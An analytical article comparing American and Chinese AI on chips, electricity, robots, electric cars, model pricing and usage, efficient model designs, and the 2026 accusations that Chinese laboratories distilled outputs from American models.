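Chinese developers have complained for years about their limited access to advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report for DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

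A month before Altman's interview, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that month that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his own team needed most of its computing power to meet customer demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

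Developers' complaints about the shortage match the outside estimates, though those seeking permission to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stress it. Some companies, however, report success with Chinese hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked comments by Liang on Huawei's systems. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can now handle large training runs, which DeepSeek's failure with R2 had put in doubt.

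### Electricity

China has plenty of electricity but too few chips to use it, the opposite of the United States' problem. China's National Energy Administration reported about 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, up 16%, or roughly 540 gigawatts, from a year earlier. The US Energy Information Administration counted 53 gigawatts of new large power plants in the same year, about a tenth as much. The counts differ slightly because China's includes rooftop solar panels.

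Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum. But even if the new plants ran at a fifth of capacity, they would supply an average of 108 gigawatts. The Horinger data centre uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. If each of the roughly two million H100-equivalents in China used as much, they would need 4.2 gigawatts before cooling, about 4% of what one year's new plants would supply.

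Electricity is tighter in the United States. Suppose 78% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes in 2026 go there and each needs 0.75 kilowatts, roughly the figure for its recent chips. They would use 13 gigawatts, or a quarter of the maximum output of all the large power plants the country added in 2025. Chips from Google and others would add to that.

China's electricity surplus also makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate. Horinger needs about 60% more electricity per unit of computing power than a server full of H100s, a four-year-old chip. This mostly means a larger electricity bill for Huawei, but it would be a serious drawback for an American company waiting for a grid connection.

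Connection times are harder to compare because there is no comparable national figure for China. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia's data centres, the world's largest cluster, warned that a large new site might wait up to seven years for power. Horinger gives some idea of the pace in China. Workers started clearing land there in October 2023, the first building was running 20 months later, and the site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026. Epoch finds that each building took about two years from the start of work on its shell to full operation.

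Comparing China's two years with America's seven is unfair, because the American figure is a worst case and the Chinese one covers a successful site. Some American companies also avoid the wait by generating their own power. Horinger has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre owned by Musk's SpaceX. In August 2025, Altman thought China could probably build faster. That is plausible for power stations and grids, but it isn't true of finished AI data centres, because China lacks the chips to fill them.

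### Industrial and humanoid robots

China installs far more factory robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500. The gap is widening, as installations rose by 20% in a year in China and by 12% in the United States.

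These figures count robots by where they were installed, regardless of who made them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, or 55%, down from 57% the year before. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27%, while Chinese manufacturers' grew by 15%. Chinese companies still sold about five times as many robots in China as all suppliers combined installed in the United States.

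Chinese factories are buying the most robots partly because of China's size, but they are not yet the most automated. Computer & Automation reports that China has 166 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States ranks eighth on this measure, ahead of China.

Few of these machines have much to do with frontier AI. A robot arm that welds the same joint all day follows a fixed program. Humanoid robots are a closer test of progress in AI, because their makers hope AI models will let the robots do many kinds of work in places built for people.

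The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. It attributed about 80% of them to three Chinese companies, AgiBot (5,168), Unitree (4,200) and UBTech (1,000). Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known American developers, shipped about 150 each. These figures are approximate, and Unitree itself claimed more than 5,500.

Shipments don't measure how many humanoids are doing a job, because many buyers are laboratories and universities, and others use the robots for performances or to collect training data. A better measure would be how many hours the robots work without human help, and how their output compares with that of a person or a simpler machine. No country publishes such figures, so although China clearly makes the most humanoids, it is unclear which country's are the most useful.

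### Electric cars and batteries

The evidence is better for electric cars, because people buy them to drive. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025* reports that factories in China made 12.4 million of the 17.3 million electric cars produced worldwide in 2024, or 72%. The Chinese total includes plug-in hybrids and cars from Tesla's Shanghai factory. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold 2.26 million fully electric cars and Tesla sold 1.64 million. It was the first year in which BYD sold more than Tesla.

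BYD and another Chinese company, CATL, also supplied more than half of the world's electric-car batteries in 2024. Chinese companies lead this industry in both volume and price. Cars and batteries don't rely on the most advanced chips, so the export controls that hold back Huawei have had little effect on the industry.

The table compares the fields, using the latest year with good figures.

| Layer or field | Who leads | By how much | How sure the evidence is |
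|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance | United States | Three to four years | Good for specifications, weaker for actual use |
| AI chip production, 2026 | United States | Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei | Fair: estimates, but the gap far exceeds the error |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States | About two generations | Good for the lead, weak for Chinese output |
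| Total AI computing power | United States | About seven times | Fair: smuggling and remote use are uncertain |
| Training compute per model | United States | About 16 times for GPT-5 over Kimi K2 Thinking | Weak: the GPT-5 figure is speculative |
| New generating capacity, 2025 | China | About ten times | Good for capacity, weak for connection times |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | China | About nine times | Good, but the United States has more per worker |
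| Humanoid robots shipped, 2025 | China | About 80% of the world total from three companies | Fair for units, almost none for useful work |
| Electric cars made, 2024 | China | 72% of the world total | Good |

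## How cheap are Chinese models, and who uses them?

DeepSeek charges about 94% less for the output of its V4.1 Flash model than OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol, its mid-priced model. But OpenAI also sells a small model that costs less than DeepSeek's. Chinese models are most popular in countries with little access to American services and among developers who want cheap models. That is a commercial achievement, but only weak evidence that the models are near the frontier.

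### Prices in February and now

Developers who build a product on someone else's model usually pay by the token, with one price for input (everything the model reads) and a higher one for output (everything it writes). Input that the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, is much cheaper because the company running the model can cache the results and reuse them.

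When Altman spoke in February 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 for a million tokens of fresh input, 84% less than the $1.75 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2. Press reports put the difference at 95%. That figure is closer for output, where DeepSeek's $0.42 was 97% below OpenAI's $14.

The table shows prices per million tokens this autumn. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a second OpenAI price list for Luna, and Franzen's (2026) *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

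| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (mid-priced) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (flagship) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

DeepSeek is not clearly cheaper than it was in February. At off-peak times, its uncached input costs about half as much as it did then, but its output costs over 40% more. At peak times, both cost more than they did in February. OpenAI's models now span a wider price range. Its flagship costs nearly three times as much for output as GPT-5.2 did, while a small model costs less than DeepSeek for everything except cached input.

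DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours of 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, so an office in New York pays the lower rate throughout its working day. Charging double during Chinese working hours makes sense for a company that is short of chips and wants customers to spread out their use.

DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in May, then announced a rise in August. *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026) described the rise as fourfold. That is roughly right for output at peak times, which went from $0.87 to $3.96, or 4.6 times as much. Off-peak prices rose to 2.3 times their previous level for output and 1.5 times for fresh input.

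American companies also cut prices that summer. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July, about a month after announcing it, and Anthropic made a temporary launch price for Claude Sonnet 5 permanent in August. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes the cuts to Chinese competition. OpenAI credited its September cuts to better inference and caching, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. Both explanations can be true, since efficiency lowers a company's costs and competition gives it a reason to pass the savings on. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, offers some direct evidence of competition in Luna's case, pointing out that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

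### Why the price of a token can mislead

The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. At February's input prices, DeepSeek's cost advantage would have disappeared if its model had needed 6.25 times as many input tokens as OpenAI's. A model that reasons at length before answering, or fails and has to start again, can use several times as many tokens as one that doesn't. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, though the company is promoting its own product.

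Chinese models vary widely in cost. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 costs about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek V4 Pro costs a small fraction of that.

Cached input matters most for agents, which reread the whole conversation at every step. Woolf says it makes up 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure. Take a hypothetical job with 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 fresh ones and 100,000 of output:

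- **GPT-6.2 Astra:** $9.60
- **GPT-6.2 Sol:** $2.40
- **GPT-6 Luna:** $0.17
- **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:** $0.12 off-peak, $0.24 at peak

Cached tokens are 97% of the tokens in this example but 42% of Sol's bill, so Woolf's range is more believable as a share of tokens than of money. Off-peak, DeepSeek's model would have to use 20 times as many tokens as Sol to lose its price advantage, but only about 40% more than Luna. At peak times, Luna is already cheaper. None of these figures includes the cost of a wrong answer, which for serious work can easily exceed the whole bill.

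### DeepSeek's share by country

The most quoted figures on who uses Chinese AI come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), published in January. It estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Use was low in North America and Europe.

Heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* gives 18% for Ethiopia, while Republic World (2026) gives 11% to 14% for a group of African countries that includes Ethiopia. Microsoft's report shows Ethiopia only as a shaded band on a map, so the 18% is less reliable than the four figures above.

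*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates AI use in general. Microsoft uses anonymised data from Windows computers, which record visits to a list of AI sites, and excludes people who use their computers for less than 90 minutes a month. It multiplies the share who visit AI sites by an estimate of how many people have a computer, then scales the result up for phones using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. Microsoft doesn't explain how it derived DeepSeek's share from these estimates.

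This method has several weaknesses that bear on the DeepSeek figures:

- **Thin data:** Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data from Russia, Iran and, in part, China. They had too little from Ethiopia for a separate estimate of AI use and pooled it with seven other East African countries.
- **Missing rivals:** Their list of sites includes Baidu's and Alibaba's chatbots but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China, or Moonshot's Kimi. If Microsoft used the same list in January, 89% is too high for China.
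- **Phones:** The method assumes that people use AI on phones much as they do on computers. Yet ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's popularity in many places went with its being the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones.
- **Private copies:** A company that runs DeepSeek's published model on its own servers never visits DeepSeek's site, so Microsoft misses it.

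DeepSeek's large market share in Belarus and Russia also represents only a small part of the population, because few people there use AI. Misra and colleagues estimate that 7.6% of working-age people in both countries used AI in mid-2025. If DeepSeek's market share means its share of those users, about 4% of working-age Belarusians and 3% of working-age Russians used it. The figures are also becoming dated, since they describe the second half of 2025, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) focuses on overall adoption and does not update them.

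In most of the countries at the top of the list, either American companies restrict their services or the government restricts foreign ones. DeepSeek's main advantage in Belarus and Cuba may be that people can use it at all. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributes this to the free chatbot and to promotion by partners such as Huawei.

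### Downloads and marketplaces

Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to models from many companies, studied 100 trillion tokens of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13% over the year.

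These figures predate Altman's interview, but later reports are consistent with them. In June 2026, Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reported that large companies and start-ups annoyed by rising AI bills were moving to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. In September, the headline of TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* said that Chinese models were driving American companies out of the open-model market.

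Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once can serve a million customers. OpenRouter counts actual use, but its customers are developers who like to compare models. A large company that has a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic has little reason to use a marketplace.

Neither figure measures revenue. If Chinese models produced 30% of a marketplace's output tokens at V4.1 Flash's off-peak price of $0.60 per million, and American models produced the other 70% at Sol's price of $10, the Chinese models would bring in 2.5% of the revenue. Even that may not reach China, because anyone can host an open-weight model and keep the fee. In token totals, a million tokens used to sort customer emails also count the same as a million used to find a flaw in a bank's software.

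### Brad Smith and the telecoms precedent

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed to Chinese subsidies as an explanation for cheap Chinese AI. In his own interview with CNBC at the New Delhi summit, he said American companies should "maybe even worry a little bit about" the subsidies, TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about, maybe even worry* reported. He cited telecoms as a precedent. State support helped Huawei and ZTE expand around the world, while some American equipment makers disappeared and Ericsson and Nokia were "thrown on the defensive".

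Smith thought the same could happen in AI, especially in developing countries, where a cheap and adequate system may beat a better one. According to Invezz's *Microsoft's Brad Smith sounds alarm on China's state-backed AI push* (2026), he pointed out that Huawei and Alibaba already had data centres abroad that Beijing could easily subsidise. He accepted that the United States still had better chips, and proposed that American companies compete with support from their own governments.

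China does subsidize AI. TechRadar lists a national AI fund of about $8.4 billion, local vouchers that reduce the cost of computing, and cheap energy. But these subsidies seem too small to explain the price gap. The fund supports early-stage projects, and Microsoft alone plans to spend about six times as much, $50 billion, on AI in developing countries by 2030. Cheap electricity can't explain much either. An Nvidia B300 that costs $40,000 and lasts four years costs $1.14 an hour. If it draws 1.9 kilowatts and electricity costs a hypothetical $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, power adds $0.15 an hour. Halving the electricity price would reduce the total by 6%, far less than the 90% price gap.

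Low prices can also be explained without government support. Many Chinese models are efficient because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports that leading ones may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign rivals. Domestic competition may also lower prices. Analysts in Jiang (2026), *AI for less*, say Chinese companies are using discounts to compete for market share, and Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports price cuts of up to 99% in six months. Zhou also finds that the companies' strategies are diverging, with at least one charging frontier prices.

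Margins were probably thin, at least before August. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an unnamed industry insider who said in June that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone. If that was true, customers were paying almost nothing towards the chips, so the state or private investors must have been covering them, though the remark doesn't show which. The price rise in August is some evidence against predatory pricing, because a company trying to drive out its rivals would normally wait until they had gone before charging more.

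GPT-6 Luna is better evidence that subsidies aren't the main cause of the low prices. OpenAI charges less for it than DeepSeek charges for its model on most kinds of token, without Chinese vouchers or electricity. OpenAI may be selling it at a loss, but that would mean private investment can lower prices as much as state subsidies can.

The telecoms comparison also fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. An operator that installs Huawei's antennas keeps them for years, and replacing them is expensive. A developer can switch models by changing a setting, as Woolf notes, so a company that loses customers to a subsidised rival can win them back with a better product. Smith's warning is more convincing for data centres, government systems and the default chatbot on a phone, which are harder to replace.

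Smith also has a stake in this, since Microsoft competes for these customers and would benefit from the support he wants. An opinion piece on Techstrong.it mocks his warning as an old routine. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States, over four times the size of the Chinese AI fund. The two sums are for different things, and China has supported its own chipmakers too, but a subsidy to one side doesn't by itself show that the contest is unfair.

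### Popularity and the frontier

Wide use is weak evidence that a model is near the frontier. A free chatbot that works in Minsk or comes installed on a cheap phone can gain millions of users while trailing the best models by a year. Usage is better evidence of quality where people can choose freely, as developers on OpenRouter can. Even there, it shows only that a model is good enough for its price, not that it is among the best.

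OpenAI's price cuts are more revealing. Between June and November, it cut the input price of its small Luna models by 90% and that of its mid-priced Sol models by 60%. The price of its flagship, Astra, which was released only in September, has fallen by 20%. This is the pattern one would expect if Chinese models were close substitutes for ordinary work but poor ones for the hardest, though smaller models may also be easier to make cheaper, and Astra's price has had less time to fall. Astra's output still costs 67 times as much as V4.1 Flash's off-peak, a price OpenAI could hardly charge if its customers thought the two were interchangeable.

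## What explains the speed of Chinese progress in AI?

Chinese companies have kept up with the American frontier by designing efficient models, learning from the outputs of stronger American models (distillation), pursuing approaches the leaders had already shown to work, and training largely on foreign chips. Outsiders can measure the savings from efficient design fairly well, but not how much capability comes from distillation, the cause American officials stress most. If distillation supplied a quarter of Chinese progress, ending it would add at most about three months to the gap each year.

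The progress needs explaining because Chinese companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and the gap with OpenAI was even wider. State subsidies are too small to make up the difference.

### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

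The leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. In most layers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the router picks six of 384 experts, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One additional expert runs for every token.

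The table shows how few parameters the models use at a time. The figures for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 come from *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), and the others come from the developers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
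| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 1.4% |

At two operations per active parameter, V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 3.2 trillion. This 33-fold difference overstates the design's benefit, because the dense model would probably be more capable. A fairer comparison is between models of similar quality, such as DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash and the older V3.2. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3.2. In DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, before their final stage of training, V4 Flash did better on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek credits better data and training as well as the design.

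Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but not memory, because the chips have to hold all the experts, including the idle ones. This is a drawback in China, where memory is what chipmakers are shortest of. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, enough to fill ten of Huawei's 950DT chips. Moonshot AI recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators.

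American companies also use the mixture-of-experts design, as OpenAI did in its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The design helps explain how Chinese companies manage with fewer chips, but it can explain their catching up only if they use it better than their American rivals do.

### Cheaper attention

Chinese laboratories have also published ways to save memory, mainly by changing attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to earlier ones. Standard attention stores a key and a value for every token the model has read. To write the next token, the model compares that token's query with all the stored keys to determine how much each value contributes. After a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons in every layer. The stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, also take up scarce high-bandwidth memory.

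DeepSeek V4 reduces both costs by alternating between two kinds of layer. With a million tokens of context, the first kind, compressed sparse attention, works as follows:

1. It merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, leaving 250,000 entries.
2. A small network, the indexer, scores these entries using cheap 4-bit arithmetic.
3. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
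4. It applies ordinary attention to those entries and to the latest 128 tokens, which it leaves uncompressed.

The layers in between merge every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for each layer to use them all.

With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters. V4 Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the computation.

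By September DeepSeek had cut the cache again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, a quarter the size of V4 Flash's and 1/437 the size of the company's first model's. A million-token conversation now takes up 0.89 gigabytes. At the first model's rate it would take up 389 gigabytes, the memory of nearly three 950DT chips.

Moonshot uses a different method, Kimi Delta Attention, in most of Kimi K3's layers. These layers keep a table of fixed size instead of an entry for every token, so their memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. They correct the table as each token arrives, while older information fades.

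Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese laboratories found efficient methods because they had less computing power. He says American laboratories at first just applied more computing power to an inefficient technique. His explanation of the Chinese laboratories' progress is plausible, but his claim about the American ones is hard to check because they don't publish the designs of their best models.

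Efficient attention makes a model cheaper to run, but not necessarily better. Moonshot estimates that K3's design, data and training methods together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. If so, Moonshot could match a K2-style model with 40% of the training compute. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the roughly 16-fold difference in training compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and American laboratories were improving their methods too.

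K3's results are also weaker evidence of efficiency than they seem. scaling01 cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor implying that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's tests, but if that figure is right, K3 has nearly twice as many parameters. scaling01 also finds that K3 still needs more reasoning than American models to reach its answers.

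DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a better example. Its base model performs about as well as V4 Pro's with a third of the total parameters. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens and V4 Pro on 33 trillion, which by the usual rule of thumb took 4.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. DeepSeek therefore reached a similar level about five months later with less than half the training compute. The company attributes this partly to better training data. It says the final stage of training used no new algorithms, only more and better data and tasks.

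Better data could come from DeepSeek's own work, from American models, or from both, so outsiders find it hard to separate efficiency from distillation.

### Three ways to learn from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. The simplest way is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to reproduce them. Anyone who can question the teacher can do this, but the answers show only the words it produced, not the probabilities it assigned to other words.

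A student can learn more from the teacher's full output probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The results were", and the teacher gives "good" a 70% chance of coming next, "mixed" 25% and "bad" 5%. A written answer might show only "good", but the probabilities also show that "mixed" is reasonable and "bad" is unlikely. One common measure of how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's q is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every possible next token:

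D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

D is zero if the two match exactly. If the student gives the three words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, D is 0.23. If training changes these to 65%, 25% and 10%, D falls to 0.02.

DeepSeek used this method for V4, with more than ten of its own specialist models as teachers, including ones for mathematics and coding. The student writes a text, and at each token DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities with a teacher's across a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. This comparison requires access to the teacher's internal calculations, which a rival doesn't have for a closed model such as Claude. V4 therefore shows that distillation can be an ordinary way for a company to combine its own models.

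The teacher can also grade several answers that the student writes, and the student learns to produce answers that earn higher grades. A grade carries less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own mistakes. scaling01 counts this method as distillation too. DeepSeek says V4 grades its own work on tasks that are hard to check automatically, with the help of a small number of human judgements.

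### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek had been systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, days after Altman's interview, Anthropic accused three companies of breaking its terms of service through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader.

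The US government then made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable named the same three companies that Anthropic had named. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, the government threatened sanctions.

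On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of interactions since late 2024, MeriTalk reports. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called this practice, known as distillation, "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. Altman had said that summer that distillation wasn't among his ten biggest worries.

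Anthropic also published new figures in September, attributing campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the totals for five of them. The totals are all minimums, and because they cover different periods, daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
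|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government answered the later charges. In July it accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). In September the Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according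 to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company uses its own models. But Anthropic complains that rivals took Claude's outputs without permission, which the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address.

### How much did distillation help?

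Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no figure. The federal agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale of the campaigns. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried to learn from Claude, but doesn't measure how much its own model improved. The company may not have trained on all of the answers.

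The companies' behaviour is better evidence that they found the outputs useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which a company would be unlikely to do if the data made no difference.

Chinese models' strengths are also consistent with copying. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding and tool use, where Chinese models have come closest to the frontier. Chinese models are much weaker at hacking, where American companies filter their models' answers and leave less to copy. But laboratories could also have improved quickly at coding and tool use without Claude, because both are popular benchmark subjects in which programs can check many of the answers.

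However, the companies that used Claude most did not have the best models. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic didn't accuse Zhipu that month, when Zhipu's GLM-5 ranked first among open-weight models. In the summer Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot released the stronger model. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic can count only the use of Claude that it detects, and a few well-chosen questions may be worth more than millions of routine ones. Still, if distillation were the main cause of progress, one would expect the heaviest users of Claude to have better models.

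The amount of text also limits what distillation can explain. The agencies described "billions of tokens" over "millions of interactions", which suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per interaction. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 151 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. But it could matter a great deal in the final stage of training, when the model learns to reason and use tools from much less data.

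Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true of the low cost of developing the models, since answers from another company's model can replace expensive data and experiments. The federal agencies claim that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost at $5.6 million, although DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run. But training on Claude's answers doesn't shrink a KV cache or reduce the number of active parameters. Those savings come from designs that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published and that other developers can check.

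*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers doubt the specific charge against Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations. These innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can invent a new kind of attention and also train on a rival's answers. K3's first place in front-end coding is better evidence of original work, because a model that only imitates others would be unlikely to beat all of them.

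### The follower's advantage

A follower can save effort without using the leader's model, because the leader's products show what is possible. If a leading laboratory tries ten ideas for every one that works, a follower that can tell which one worked needs to run about a tenth as many experiments. This greatly reduces the computing power the follower needs, because experiments use far more of it than the final training run.

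Reasoning models are the clearest example. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024 without publishing its full method, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek still had to work out how to train such a model, but it knew the effort could succeed.

This advantage helps a follower stay close but does little to help it overtake, because it has fewer proven ideas left to copy as it approaches the frontier. This is consistent with Chinese models' record on the ECI since 2023, where they trailed by an average of seven months and never took the lead.

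European companies could see the same American products, so that alone doesn't explain why Chinese companies in particular have followed so closely. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown little interest. China must also have had something else, such as more companies willing to try, more researchers, or more chips.

Some of the speed may not be real. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had progressed faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation and the follower's advantage could explain this. The faster progress could also have arisen because laboratories trained towards well-known tests, because analysts tend to watch the Chinese companies whose risky bets paid off, or because the period was a lucky one.

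### Shared methods and trained researchers

Followers also learn from published research, and DeepSeek V4 draws on work from both countries. Its basic architecture, the Transformer, comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. DeepSeek trained most of the model with Muon, a method that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot then adapted for large models. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI for two smaller techniques.

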